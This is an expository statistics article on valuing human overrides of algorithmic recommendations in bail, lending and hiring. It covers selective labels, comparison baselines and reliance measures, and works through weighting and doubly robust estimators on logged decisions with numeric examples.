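# Estimating the value of human overrides of algorithms from logged decisions

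## What a log of recommendations and decisions records, and what it leaves out

In algorithmic decision support, a statistical model scores a case and recommends a decision, and a person then decides. For example, a bail judge sees a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, and a loan officer sees a recommendation to approve or refuse. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools for pretrial decisions. People do not always follow the recommendations. In a trial described in the same paper, caseworkers largely ignored suggestions about which employment programme suited a jobseeker.

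An override is a final human decision that differs from the algorithm's recommendation. The reviewer who makes it may have information about the case that the algorithm lacks, but may also be tired, prejudiced or wrong. To find out which matters more, an organisation can start with its log, the stored record of each case.

The log has four main parts. X stands for the recorded features of the case, such as income and past arrears. A is the algorithm's recommendation, coded 1 for approve (or release) and 0 for refuse (or detain). D is the reviewer's decision, coded the same way. Y is the outcome, measured on whatever scale the organisation cares about. A harsh override is a refusal where the algorithm recommended approval (A = 1, D = 0), and a lenient override is the reverse (A = 0, D = 1).

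Each case has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if the reviewer approves it and Y(0) if the reviewer refuses it. Only one of them happens, and the log records it as Y, which equals Y(D). If the algorithm had decided alone, the outcome would have been Y(A). The override value, measured against the algorithm alone, is the average of Y(D) minus the average of Y(A) over the same cases.

This notation assumes that the outcome depends on the decision and not on who or what made it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this assumption could fail in court. A judge might tell an arrestee what the algorithm recommended, and the arrestee might behave differently as a result. The notation also assumes that the decision in one case does not change the outcome in another.

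### Selective labels

A lender learns whether an applicant would repay only if an officer approves the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, named this problem and illustrated it with bail, where a court sees whether defendants return for trial only if a judge releases them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists instances of it in diagnostic testing, child welfare, hiring, credit and financial auditing.

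Outcome data is missing for overrides in one direction but not the other. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that made very small loans. When the officer approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. When the officer refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment to record because no loan was made.

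### A loan example

A hypothetical lender has 10,000 applications. Its algorithm recommends approving 8,000, which fall into a low-risk band and a middle band, and refusing the other 2,000.

| Group | Algorithm recommends | Applications | Officers approve | Defaults among approved | Officers refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk band | Approve | 6,000 | 5,900 | 177 (3%) | 100 |
| Middle band | Approve | 2,000 | 1,700 | 204 (12%) | 300 |
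| Remainder | Refuse | 2,000 | 600 | 60 (10%) | 1,400 |
| All | | 10,000 | 8,200 | 441 (5.4%) | 1,800 |

A repaid loan gains the lender 1 unit, a default loses 5, and a refusal counts as 0. So Y(0) is always 0, and the only unknown is Y(1) for the 1,800 people whom the officers refused. (Setting a refusal at 0 takes the lender's point of view. As D'Amour notes, the cost of wrongly refusing someone falls mostly on the applicant.)

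Suppose the officers' decisions are compared with those of the algorithm alone, though other comparisons are possible, such as with officers who never see a recommendation. Each application then adds (D − A) × (Y(1) − Y(0)) to the total. Where officer and algorithm agree, D − A is zero, so the application adds nothing, whatever the applicant would have done with the money. They agree on 9,000 applications, 7,600 that both would approve and 1,400 that both would refuse, so the total depends only on the 1,000 where they disagree.

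The log contains everything needed to value the 600 lenient overrides. Of these borrowers, 540 repaid and 60 defaulted, for a net gain of 540 − 300 = 240 units. The algorithm alone would have refused them all and earned nothing, so these overrides are worth +240 units.

The lender earned 0 from the 400 harsh overrides. If the algorithm had decided alone, the lender would have made these loans, and d of the applicants would have defaulted. The loans would have earned (400 − d) − 5d, or 400 − 6d. Refusing them was therefore worth 6d − 400, but nobody can observe d because the loans were never made.

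The two parts add up to 6d − 160 units, or (6d − 160)/10,000 per application. If 27 or more of the 400 would have defaulted, the officers' overrides as a whole made money. The harsh overrides alone made money only if at least 67 would have defaulted, a little over one in six. Without further assumptions, the log is compatible with any d from 0 to 400.

Cancelling the agreed cases before estimating keeps irrelevant uncertainty out of the comparison between the officers and the algorithm. Suppose the lender cares about accuracy instead of money, and counts a refusal as correct if the applicant would have defaulted. The officers' accuracy and the algorithm's then both depend on the same 1,800 unseen outcomes. An analyst who put a range on each accuracy and subtracted one range from the other would count the uncertainty about the 1,400 joint refusals twice, although those applicants are refused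 either way. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, show that working with the difference directly removes this redundant uncertainty. In the example, the only missing outcomes that affect the difference in accuracy are those of the 400 harsh overrides.

### Why a longer log does not reveal d

An analyst cannot safely assume that refused applicants would have defaulted as often as approved applicants with the same features, because officers do not refuse at random. An officer may have phoned an employer and learned that the applicant was about to lose their job. If the log leaves out the call, what the officer learned is private information, meaning something the reviewer knew about the case that the log does not record.

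*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large American city. It defines private information a little differently, as information the judge has and the algorithm does not. Much of this information was written in the report each judge received, which described the charges in detail and could mention that a defendant was homeless. In about 10% of cases, a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, usually a perceived threat to the community. The researchers collected copies of these reports and coded their contents. Once a fact is in the data, it no longer hinders estimation, even if the algorithm never used it.

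A reviewer's private information can be useless. Angelova and colleagues give the example of whether the local football team won that week. The reviewer's reasons matter for the estimate only if they are related to how the case would have turned out. If the decision is unrelated to the potential outcomes among cases with the same logged features, there is no unlogged confounding, and the approved applicants can stand in for the refused ones. Analysts cannot confirm this from the log, because a test would need the missing outcomes.

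Statisticians say a quantity is identified if unlimited data of the same kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. Suppose the lender had ten million applications in the same proportions. We would then know the default rate among lenient overrides almost exactly, so the value of those overrides is point identified. We would still not know the default rate among harsh overrides. Without an added assumption, the data only confine that rate to a range, which is called partial identification. A larger log therefore solves the problem of a small sample, but not a lack of identification.

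Positivity is a separate requirement that every kind of case has some chance of receiving each decision being compared. The low-risk band meets it, but with few refusals, since officers refuse only one applicant in 60 there. If officers never approved anyone with a recent bankruptcy, the log would contain no repayment records for such applicants, and any estimate for them would have to be extrapolated from other kinds of applicants. Private information can invalidate the comparison even when positivity holds comfortably. Officers refuse 15% of the middle band, so both decisions are common there, but the 300 refused may be the ones with problems that officers saw and the log doesn't record.

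### Why override statistics mislead

Organisations often track how frequently staff override the algorithm. In the example, the override rate is 10% overall, 5% where the algorithm recommended approval and 30% where it recommended refusal. These rates are the same whatever the value of d, although the overrides lose 100 units when d = 10 and gain 1,040 when d = 200.

Real bail decisions show the same thing. Judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations, or 18% of all recommendations. Angelova and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it and 90% did worse, yet the two groups overrode at similar rates and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. A judge may also override the algorithm without disagreeing about risk, by ranking defendants exactly as it does but preferring to release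 fewer of them.

A high override rate therefore doesn't show that reviewers were careful, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) gives auditors of human oversight the same warning. A falling rate is just as hard to interpret, because the algorithm may have improved or, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests, reviewers may have become more willing to go along with it.

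A reviewer can agree with a recommendation without being influenced by it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, classify decisions by whether they would match the recommendation if the reviewer saw it and if the reviewer didn't. A decision is "always aligned" if it would match in both cases, "yielding" if it would match only when the reviewer sees the recommendation, "contrarian" if it would match only when the reviewer doesn't, and "never aligned" if it would match in neither case. The lender's 9,000 agreements include both always aligned and yielding decisions, which look the same in the log.

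Ben-Michael and colleagues report that, in an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge went against the algorithm's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. They also report that showing it to the judge raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement would have occurred even if the judge had not seen the recommendation.

Default rates can also mislead the lender about the value of overrides. Borrowers approved against the recommendation default at 10%, twice the 5.0% rate among borrowers whom both the officer and the algorithm approved. These lenient overrides are still profitable on average, because at these payoffs a loan is worth making as long as the chance of default is below one in six. If a manager forbade them because of their higher default rate, the default rate of the whole portfolio would fall from 5.4% to 5.0%, but the lender would be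 240 units poorer. A lenient override should therefore be compared with refusing the same applicant, not with approving a safer one.

In the court data, too, defendants released against a detention recommendation were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be rearrested than defendants released in line with a release recommendation. This is roughly what one would expect if the algorithm sorts people by risk at all, and it does not show that the judges were wrong to release the first group.

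The log also has a bias in the other direction, which makes the algorithm look better than it is. Of the 8,000 applicants the algorithm recommended for approval, 7,600 got loans, and the log shows a default rate of 5.0% for those borrowers only. If d is 100, meaning that 100 of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, the rate for all 8,000 would have been 6.0%. The officers' refusals lowered the algorithm's observed default rate, but a table of observed defaults doesn't show that effect.

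### What a usable log must hold

Some organisations will soon have to keep logs by law. The EU's AI Act requires logging capabilities for high-risk systems, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations for uses listed in the Act's Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. A log that satisfies a regulator may still be useless for estimating the value of overrides, often because it lacks some ordinary detail.

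The log has to record the recommendation as the reviewer saw it. In the bail study, judges saw scores from 1 to 6, while the underlying points ran up to 73 for the risk of missing court and 30 for the risk of a new arrest. An analyst needs the displayed score to understand the judge's behaviour and the underlying points to compare similar defendants. Wang and Baiocchi point out that the system can compute and store a recommendation even when the reviewer isn't shown one. The log can then note that it was hidden.

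The log should also record the algorithm's version. Without it, an analyst could mistake a change in the model for a change in how people make decisions. The court's tool had been updated several times, and the researchers studied only the version used from 2016 to early 2020.

Recording the reviewer's identity, even as a stable code, makes it possible to compare reviewers who handle similar cases. The times of the recommendation and the decision show which shift a case fell in and how long the reviewer had been working with the tool. They also help match each recommendation to the right decision, which is not always straightforward. To isolate the first bail hearing in each case, Angelova and colleagues dropped 12,848 observations whose risk score was not dated within a week of the bail date.

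When people give a reason for a decision, the log captures some of the information that only they had. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends documenting reasons for agreement as well as disagreement. This is sensible, because requiring an explanation only for overrides makes agreeing easier. Stated reasons are not always the real ones, but "employer confirmed redundancy" is far more useful to an analyst than an empty field.

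The last item is the outcome, with the date someone checked it, because a loan made last month has hardly had time to fail. Refused cases need a blank outcome, not a zero. In court data, for example, a detained defendant cannot miss a hearing or commit a new offence outside, so the recorded misconduct is zero whatever the person would have done if released. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures computed only from observed outcomes may misrepresent true performance. Entering zeros for refused applicants is worse, because the applicants in all 400 of the lender's harsh overrides would then count as good customers wrongly refused.

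## What an override should be compared with

The lender's calculation compared the officers' decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. An organisation may want to compare overrides with a different alternative, and that choice can change the sign of the override value. This section distinguishes five alternatives.

- The recommendation as issued. Every case gets the decision the algorithm recommended, as in the lender's calculation. A lender needs this figure if it is thinking of making its current recommendations binding.
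- The algorithm at the reviewer's own approval rate. The analyst moves the algorithm's cutoff until it approves the same share of cases as the reviewer did. The difference shows whether the reviewer picks cases better than the score does.
- The reviewer without the algorithm. The same person decides the same cases without seeing a recommendation. This comparison bears on whether to show people the tool at all.
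- Random overrides. A lottery overturns as many recommended approvals and as many recommended refusals as the reviewer did. A reviewer who cannot beat it has no skill in choosing which recommendations to reject.
- Restricted overrides. The reviewer's decision stands in some kinds of case, and the recommendation binds in the rest. An organisation needs this comparison to decide where to allow discretion.

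### One officer, five comparisons

Suppose one of the lender's officers handles 1,000 applications, and we know whether each applicant would repay if approved. The algorithm sorts the applicants into four bands and recommends approving the first three. As before, a repaid loan earns 1 unit, a default loses 5 and a refusal counts as 0.

| Score band | Applicants | Would default | Algorithm recommends | Officer approves | Defaults among approved |
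|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safest) | 400 | 8 (2%) | Approve | 370 | 7 |
| 2 | 200 | 20 (10%) | Approve | 160 | 14 |
| 3 | 200 | 40 (20%) | Approve | 60 | 8 |
| 4 (riskiest) | 200 | 80 (40%) | Refuse | 10 | 3 |
| All | 1,000 | 148 | | 600 | 32 |

The officer made 210 harsh overrides and 10 lenient ones, and her loans earned 568 − 160 = 408 units. Suppose also that, without the algorithm, she would have approved 580 applicants, of whom 34 would have defaulted.

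| Alternative | Approved | Defaults | Units earned | Officer's 408 minus the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation as issued | 800 | 68 | 392 | +16 |
| Algorithm at her approval rate (bands 1 and 2) | 600 | 28 | 432 | −24 |
| Officer without the algorithm | 580 | 34 | 376 | +32 |
| Random overrides (on average) | 600 | 54 | 275 | +133 |
| Overrides allowed only in band 3 | 660 | 36 | 444 | −36 |

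So the officer improves on the recommendations as issued but does worse than the same algorithm with a stricter cutoff. The lender's cutoff was too lenient for its own payoffs, because 20% of band 3 borrowers default and the break-even rate is about 17%. She corrected this by refusing most of band 3, but she also refused 70 people in the two safest bands, only 7 of whom would have defaulted.

Random overrides do badly here because most of the applicants refused at random would be good customers. Angelova and colleagues use a cruder lottery, which ignores the score and releases people at random from the whole caseload. In the example, that lottery would approve 600 applicants, about 89 of whom would default. Random overrides are harder to beat because they leave most of the algorithm's recommendations in place.

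The last row of the table comes from valuing the overrides band by band. They lose 24 units in band 1, 4 in band 2 and 8 in band 4, and they gain 52 in band 3. Confining her discretion to band 3 would therefore beat every other arrangement in the table, provided she went on deciding band 3 as she does now. (An analyst who picks the best band after seeing the outcomes will also tend to overstate the gain, because some of it will be luck.)

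A real log would lack outcomes for the 400 people she refused. To compare her decisions with the recommendation as issued, the analyst needs the outcomes for all 210 harsh overrides. The comparison at her own approval rate requires only the outcomes for the 70 people she refused in bands 1 and 2, and she does better if at least 12 of them would have defaulted. The comparison with the restricted rule requires the same 70 outcomes. The comparison with her unaided decisions requires a record of those decisions, which the log contains only if the lender sometimes withheld the recommendation.

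### Where the threshold lies and how cases rank

A reviewer can override because she wants a different cutoff or because she ranks the cases differently by risk. In the example, moving the algorithm's cutoff to match her approval rate raises earnings from 392 to 432, a gain of 40. Replacing the algorithm's choice of 600 applicants with hers then lowers earnings to 408, a loss of 24. Her net gain of 16 therefore combines a better cutoff with a worse ranking. The lender could have gained the 40 by changing only the cutoff in the software.

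An officer who only wanted the stricter cutoff would have refused all of band 3 and overridden nothing else. That would have been 200 overrides, nearly as many as the 220 in the example.

Angelova and colleagues turn this into a measure, which they apply to bail judges. Let M(j) be the share of bad outcomes among the cases that reviewer j approves. Let s(j) be the cutoff at which the algorithm would approve the same share of cases as reviewer j, and let M(s(j)) be the share of bad outcomes among the cases it would then approve. The same-rate measure is

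ΔM(j) = M(j) − M(s(j)).

A positive value means the reviewer does worse than the algorithm. For the officer, it is 32/600 − 28/600, or about 0.7 percentage points. It is zero for a reviewer who differs from the algorithm only about the threshold.

When outcomes are simply good or bad, the lender can use this measure without deciding how the cost of approving a defaulter compares with the cost of refusing a good customer, as long as both errors cost something and neither cost varies from case to case. The officer and the algorithm both approve 600 people, so if she approves 4 more defaulters than the algorithm does, she must also refuse 4 more good customers.

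One objection is that a reviewer chooses her approval rate based on how well she can tell cases apart, so she might choose a different rate if the algorithm did the ranking. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that one could let judges "reoptimize" in this way. With the lender's payoffs this makes no difference, because approving 600 is already the algorithm's best cutoff. If a default cost 3 units instead of 5, the algorithm would earn 488 at her rate and 528 by approving 800, while she would earn 472. The algorithm's best cutoff can never do worse than the cutoff that matches her rate, so a reviewer who does worse than the algorithm at her own rate also does worse than it at its best cutoff. Since a reviewer who beats the algorithm at her own rate may still do worse than its best cutoff, I think the measure is better at showing that overrides do harm than at showing that they are worth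 keeping.

The measure also assumes that reviewers are trying to avoid the outcome the analyst counts. A judge who worries about new crimes but little about missed hearings will look unskilled if the analyst counts both equally. In the bail study, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes the assumption easier to defend. Angelova and colleagues note that it is much harder to defend in sentencing or college admissions, where decision-makers may legitimately pursue several aims.

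### What each kind of error costs

Outside the same-rate comparison, whether the officer's overrides add value depends on the relative cost of the two errors. If a default costs L units, she earns 568 − 32L and the recommendations as issued earn 732 − 68L, so she earns more only if L is above about 4.6. Her overrides gain 16 units at L = 5 and lose 56 at L = 3.

The best cutoff also depends on the costs of the two errors. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) gives the rule for hiring, and it also applies to loans. If wrongly refusing someone costs c₁ and wrongly approving someone costs c₂, one should approve when the chance of a good outcome is at least c₂/(c₁ + c₂). For the lender, this cutoff is 5/6. At L = 3 it falls to 3/4, so band 3 becomes worth approving and the cutoff that the officer tried to correct was right.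 An organisation that cannot settle on a cost ratio can instead report the ratios at which each system does better, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did for the Dane County judge.

For the lender, a refusal always counts as 0, so knowing whether an applicant would have repaid is enough to score the decision. Cash bail is harder to score because a person may pay it, go free and commit an offence. Ben-Michael and colleagues score each decision by what the person would have done if released without bail, which they acknowledge is a limitation. If someone would have offended either way, their method counts cash bail as the correct decision even though it did not prevent the offence.

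Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, study losses that depend on what would have happened under every available decision. Such a loss can penalize a decision more for causing harm than for failing to prevent it. These losses are difficult to estimate because the data show how often each outcome follows each decision, but not which combination of outcomes the same person would have had under the different decisions.

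*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) illustrates this with a bail example. Five sixths of arrestees would avoid rearrest if released, and six sevenths would avoid it under cash bail. Those averages fit two worlds that no log, however large, can distinguish. In the first, bail prevents a rearrest for 1 person in 42 and causes none. In the second, the two outcomes are independent, and bail prevents a rearrest for 6 people in 42 and causes one for 5 in 42. A judge who considers a rearrest caused by bail twice as serious as one prevented should impose bail in the first world and release arrestees in the second.

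Koch and Imai prove that, given positivity and no unlogged confounding, the data identify the difference in average loss between any two decision rules if and only if the loss is additive. An additive loss is a sum of terms that each involve only one of the potential outcomes, plus any term that does not depend on the decision. With two possible decisions, every additive loss ranks decision rules in the same order as some ordinary loss based only on the outcome that occurred. An analyst of approve-or-refuse decisions can therefore use an ordinary loss without losing any ranking that the data could identify.

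When a judge has three options, such as release, release under supervision, and detention, an additive loss may have no ordinary equivalent. For example, a penalty for detaining someone who would have behaved under supervision is additive, but no ordinary loss reproduces it. A penalty for releasing someone whose crime supervision would have prevented depends jointly on that person's outcomes under release and under supervision, so the data do not identify it without a further assumption, such as that a harsher decision never causes a crime. This matters for override studies that reduce a court's several options to release or detain.

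Researchers also dispute whether such losses are coherent. Gelman and Mikhaeil applied the original version of the bail numbers to Russian roulette, where a similar asymmetry would mean preferring a one-in-six chance of death to a one-in-seven chance. Koch and colleagues reply that the preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice when defined over all the potential outcomes, and that a weighting absurd in roulette can be reasonable in a bail court. Their reply answers the charge of incoherence, but an analyst still cannot use the log alone to estimate a non-additive loss.

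### Decisions that change without an override

A recommendation also changes decisions that the log records as agreements. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The judges may have changed their decisions without learning anything about the defendant. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models the recommendation as a default that people are reluctant to depart from, as when a judge hesitates to overrule a high-risk assessment.

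McLaughlin and Spiess describe these responses by asking what a person would decide in the same case under a recommendation to refuse, under no recommendation, and under a recommendation to approve. Two possible decisions in three situations make eight patterns, which fall into four types. People who "ignore" decide the same way in all three situations. People who "comply" follow whichever recommendation they get, and people who "defy" do the opposite. People who "change" make one decision without a recommendation and the other with either recommendation.

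The model then assumes that a recommendation can only move people towards the recommended decision, which rules out defying and changing. A person's behaviour in a case then depends only on their active decision, which is what they decide without a recommendation, and on whether they comply when they get one.

An override now means only that the reviewer's active decision differed from the recommendation and the reviewer ignored the recommendation. Agreements are still a mixture of always aligned and yielding decisions. If active decisions match what people would decide without an algorithm, all the benefit or harm of showing recommendations comes from the yielding decisions. Yielding decisions do not count towards the value of overrides measured against the recommendation as issued.

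Suppose the loan officer deferred to the algorithm in 80 cases, approving 50 people she would have refused and refusing 30 she would have approved. Those 80 decisions account for the 32 units she gains over deciding without the algorithm. Her 220 overrides account for the 16 units she gains over following every recommendation. A lender that looked only at the overrides would miss the larger gain.

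McLaughlin and Spiess ran an online hiring experiment that shows the same separation. Each of 1,083 participants made 25 hiring decisions. They knew the role an applicant wanted but not the applicant's personality type, while the algorithms used the type but not the role. Participants without recommendations decided correctly 69.5% of the time. Those given recommendations from the algorithm that was most accurate on its own reached 76.2%, about what they would have scored by following it every time, so their overrides added roughly nothing.

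Another group saw recommendations designed for the roles in which participants were unsure, since people were expected to overrule them where the role already gave the answer. This group departed from the recommendation more often, in 25.6% of cases compared with 19.7%, and scored 81.6%. No algorithm alone could exceed 76%, so the overrides added at least five points. The value of overrides thus depends on the recommendations as well as the reviewers, and a high value can mean that the algorithm leaves more for people to correct.

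People who lose the right to override an algorithm still decide the cases where it issues no recommendation. Full automation would require the algorithm to decide those cases too. McLaughlin and Spiess use "triage effect" for the result of following every recommendation issued and leaving the other cases to unaided people, and "response effect" for the difference made by how people actually respond. A loan officer bound by the recommendation might still set the repayment terms, so the outcome would depend on those terms as well as the decision.

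Restricting only some overrides may also change how people make the rest, because their responses can depend on the whole system. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people may respond differently to a recommendation to hire if the algorithm recommends hiring everyone. The 444 units from confining the officer's overrides to band 3 are therefore a projection from her present behaviour, which the restriction might alter.

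### Measuring reliance

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, tests whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same applicant, but not whether the scores improve those decisions.

Many laboratory studies combine the two by defining appropriate reliance as accepting the algorithm's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition leads to contradictions. When people given the algorithm's advice do worse than the algorithm alone, researchers conclude that they relied on it too little. Yet in several such experiments, most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which the same definition counts as relying too much.

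Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability that the final decision follows the algorithm when the person's initial judgement differed from it. If the loan officer's initial judgements match her unaided decisions, she disagreed with the algorithm in 300 cases and followed it in 80 of them, so her reliance is 27%. This can't be calculated from her override rate of 22% alone, because that rate is a share of all 1,000 cases.

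They then split the shortfall in performance into two parts. The baseline is the performance of the human alone or the algorithm alone, whichever is better, here 392 units. The ceiling is what an ideal decision-maker would earn by choosing between the two judgements in each case with the information available. Suppose the ceiling is 452, and an ideal decision-maker who had to give way as often as the officer would earn 440. Of the 60 units that combining the judgements could add, the officer loses 12 by giving way at the wrong rate (reliance loss) and 32 by giving way in the wrong cases (discrimination loss), and gains the other 16.

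Telling the officer to defer more often could recover at most the 12-unit loss, while recovering the 32-unit loss would require helping her recognise when the algorithm is likely to be wrong. To calculate either loss, the lender would have to record her judgement before she sees the recommendation, which ordinary logs do not include.

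## Estimating override value from logs by weighting and outcome models

To value overrides against the recommendations as issued, an analyst subtracts the mean of Y(A) from the mean of Y. The analyst can compute the mean of Y directly from the log, but the log records Y(A) only when reviewers followed the recommendation. The analyst therefore has to use those cases to estimate Y(A) for the overridden ones.

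### Weighting the cases where reviewers followed

Let f(X) be the follow probability, the chance that a reviewer follows the recommendation in a case with logged features X. (The algorithm computes A from logged features, so X includes A here.) Inverse propensity weighting drops the overridden cases and counts each followed case 1/f(X) times:

V_IPW = (1/n) × Σ 1{D = A} × Y / f(X)

The term 1{D = A} equals 1 if the reviewer followed the recommendation and 0 otherwise. If reviewers follow the recommendation in 85% of cases of a given kind, each followed case of that kind gets a weight of 1/0.85, or about 1.18. It counts as 1 for itself and 0.18 for similar cases that were overridden.

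To see why this works, consider all the cases with the same X. Reviewers follow the recommendation in a share f(X) of them, and in those cases Y equals Y(A). The average of 1{D = A} × Y / f(X) over the group is therefore f(X) times the mean of Y(A) among the followed cases, divided by f(X), which is just that mean. If the mean of Y(A) is the same among the overridden cases, it is also the mean for the whole group.

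In the lender's log, the only feature that matters for this calculation is the risk band.

| Band | Recommended for approval | Approved | Follow probability | Observed defaults | Weighted defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 6,000 | 5,900 | 5,900/6,000 = 0.983 | 177 | 180 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 1,700 | 1,700/2,000 = 0.85 | 204 | 240 |
| Both | 8,000 | 7,600 | | 381 | 420 |

An estimated 420 of the 8,000 applicants would have defaulted if the officers had approved them all. Of these, 381 did default, so d, the number of defaulters among the 400 harsh overrides, is 39. Approving them all would have earned the lender 8,000 − 6 × 420 = 5,480 units. The lender actually earned 5,554, so the override value is +74 units, which matches 6d − 160.

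An analyst who ignored the bands would apply the overall default rate of 5.0% to the 400 refused applicants. That gives a d of about 20 and an override value of about −40. The sign changes because the middle band contained 300 of the 400 refused applicants but only 22% of the approved borrowers.

The +74 estimate also has sampling error. If these applications are a random sample of the lender's business, the standard error is about 48 units and a 95% interval is about −21 to +169. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 600 lenient overrides, whose results vary a lot from loan to loan.

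The problem is worse when reviewers rarely follow the recommendation. If they follow it in only 2% of cases of a given kind, each followed case is weighted to represent 50 cases. *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* (Agarwal and Kakade, 2019) shows that the variance of the estimate grows roughly with the square of the weights. A common remedy is to cap the weights, which adds some bias but reduces the variance.

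Another remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. With w = 1{D = A}/f(X), the self-normalized estimate is

V_SN = Σ wY / Σ w

Suppose the weights in a log of 10,000 cases add up to 10,300. If every result were worth 1 unit, the basic formula would give an average of 1.03, while the self-normalized formula would give 1. The self-normalized formula is slightly biased in small samples but usually less noisy. In the lender's case, both formulas give the same estimate because calculating the follow probabilities separately for each band makes the weights add up to exactly 10,000.

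*Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) found self-normalizing more effective in practice than capping. It also recommends checking the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², and rejecting an estimate when it falls below 1% of the log. The lender's effective sample size is about 8,840 out of 10,000, so its weights easily pass this check.

### Predicting the missing results

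Instead of weighting, the analyst can fit an outcome model m(X), which predicts the average result of following the recommendation in cases with features X. The estimate is the average prediction over all cases, whether or not the reviewer followed the recommendation. For the lender, m(X) is 0.82 units per loan in the low-risk band, 0.28 in the middle band and 0 for a recommended refusal. The total is again 6,000 × 0.82 + 2,000 × 0.28 = 5,480 units.

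The two methods agree here because both use the same band averages. A real log may have hundreds of features and no two identical applicants, so the analyst has to fit statistical models, and the two estimates will differ. The outcome model gives steadier estimates because it avoids large weights. But if it has the wrong form, such as a straight line where risk rises sharply at some level of debt, its error can persist no matter how much data the log contains.

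### The doubly robust estimator

A doubly robust estimator starts with the outcome model's predictions and uses weighting to correct them. Writing m̂ and f̂ for the fitted models,

V_DR = (1/n) × Σ [ m̂(X) + 1{D = A} × (Y − m̂(X)) / f̂(X) ]

The second term is the prediction error in the followed cases, weighted to represent all cases. If the model predicts too many defaults among middle-band borrowers, this term lowers the prediction for the whole band.

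The lender can test this with deliberately crude models. A crude outcome model gives everyone the 5.0% default rate, regardless of band. A crude follow model gives everyone the overall follow probability of 0.95. The table shows how many defaults the doubly robust estimator then predicts among the 8,000 recommended applicants.

| | Follow probability by band | Follow probability of 0.95 for all |
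|---|---|---|
| Default rate by band | 420 | 420 |
| Default rate of 5.0% for all | 420 | 401 |

The estimate recovers 420 if at least one of the two models is good. If both are crude, the estimate is 19 defaults too low, and the override value falls back to −40.

The algebra takes two steps. Among cases with the same X, the doubly robust term averages m̂ + (f/f̂) × (m − m̂), because reviewers follow in a share f of cases and the results there average m. Subtracting the true value m leaves

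error = (m̂ − m) × (1 − f/f̂)

The overall bias is the average of this product over all cases. Suppose that in the middle band the outcome model predicts 0.33 units instead of 0.28, and the follow model gives 0.90 instead of 0.85. The outcome model alone would be wrong by 0.05 units per applicant and weighting alone by about 0.016, but the doubly robust estimate would be wrong by about 0.003.

In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) derived this product for evaluating decision rules from logs. They studied "contextual bandits", problems such as web advertising in which a system sees some features, picks one action and learns the reward for that action only. The form of their estimator came from a 1976 proposal for regression, and medical statisticians had already used similar estimators for treatment rules.

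A longer version, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015), by Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, reports tests on nine public classification datasets. The researchers knew every correct label but kept the feedback for only one randomly chosen action per case. They repeated this 500 times. The outcome model's estimates were badly biased. Weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased because the researchers had set the action probabilities themselves, and the doubly robust estimates were less noisy.

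Evaluating the fitted models on the same cases used to fit them can distort the estimate. For example, if an outcome model is so flexible that it memorizes every loan, its prediction errors on those loans are all zero, so the correction disappears no matter how badly the model would predict new loans.

Cross-fitting prevents this. The analyst divides the log into, say, five parts, fits both models on four of them, and calculates the doubly robust terms for the fifth. After repeating this for each part, the analyst averages all the terms. Every case contributes to both the fitting and the estimate, but its predictions come only from models fitted without it. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) gave the procedure its name and showed in simulations that it removes a substantial bias.

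Cross-fitting and the product form work best together. In simulations, *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) found that cross-fitting did little for estimators without the product form's protection against model error, and that estimators with the product form but no cross-fitting often gave unreliable intervals. With both, moderately accurate models are enough. In a log of 10,000 cases, sampling noise is on the order of 1/100, and if each of the two models has an error somewhat below 1/10, the product of their errors is smaller than that noise.

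### The two identification conditions

These estimators all depend on the same two conditions, in addition to the assumptions built into the notation Y(D).

1. No unlogged confounding: among cases with the same X, Y(A) is independent of D. For an average it is enough that E[Y(A) | X, D = A] = E[Y(A) | X], meaning that the followed cases are representative of all cases with those features.
2. Positivity: P(D = A | X) > 0 for every X that occurs. Reliable estimates need it to stay above some fixed minimum, a stronger condition that Liu and colleagues call strict overlap.

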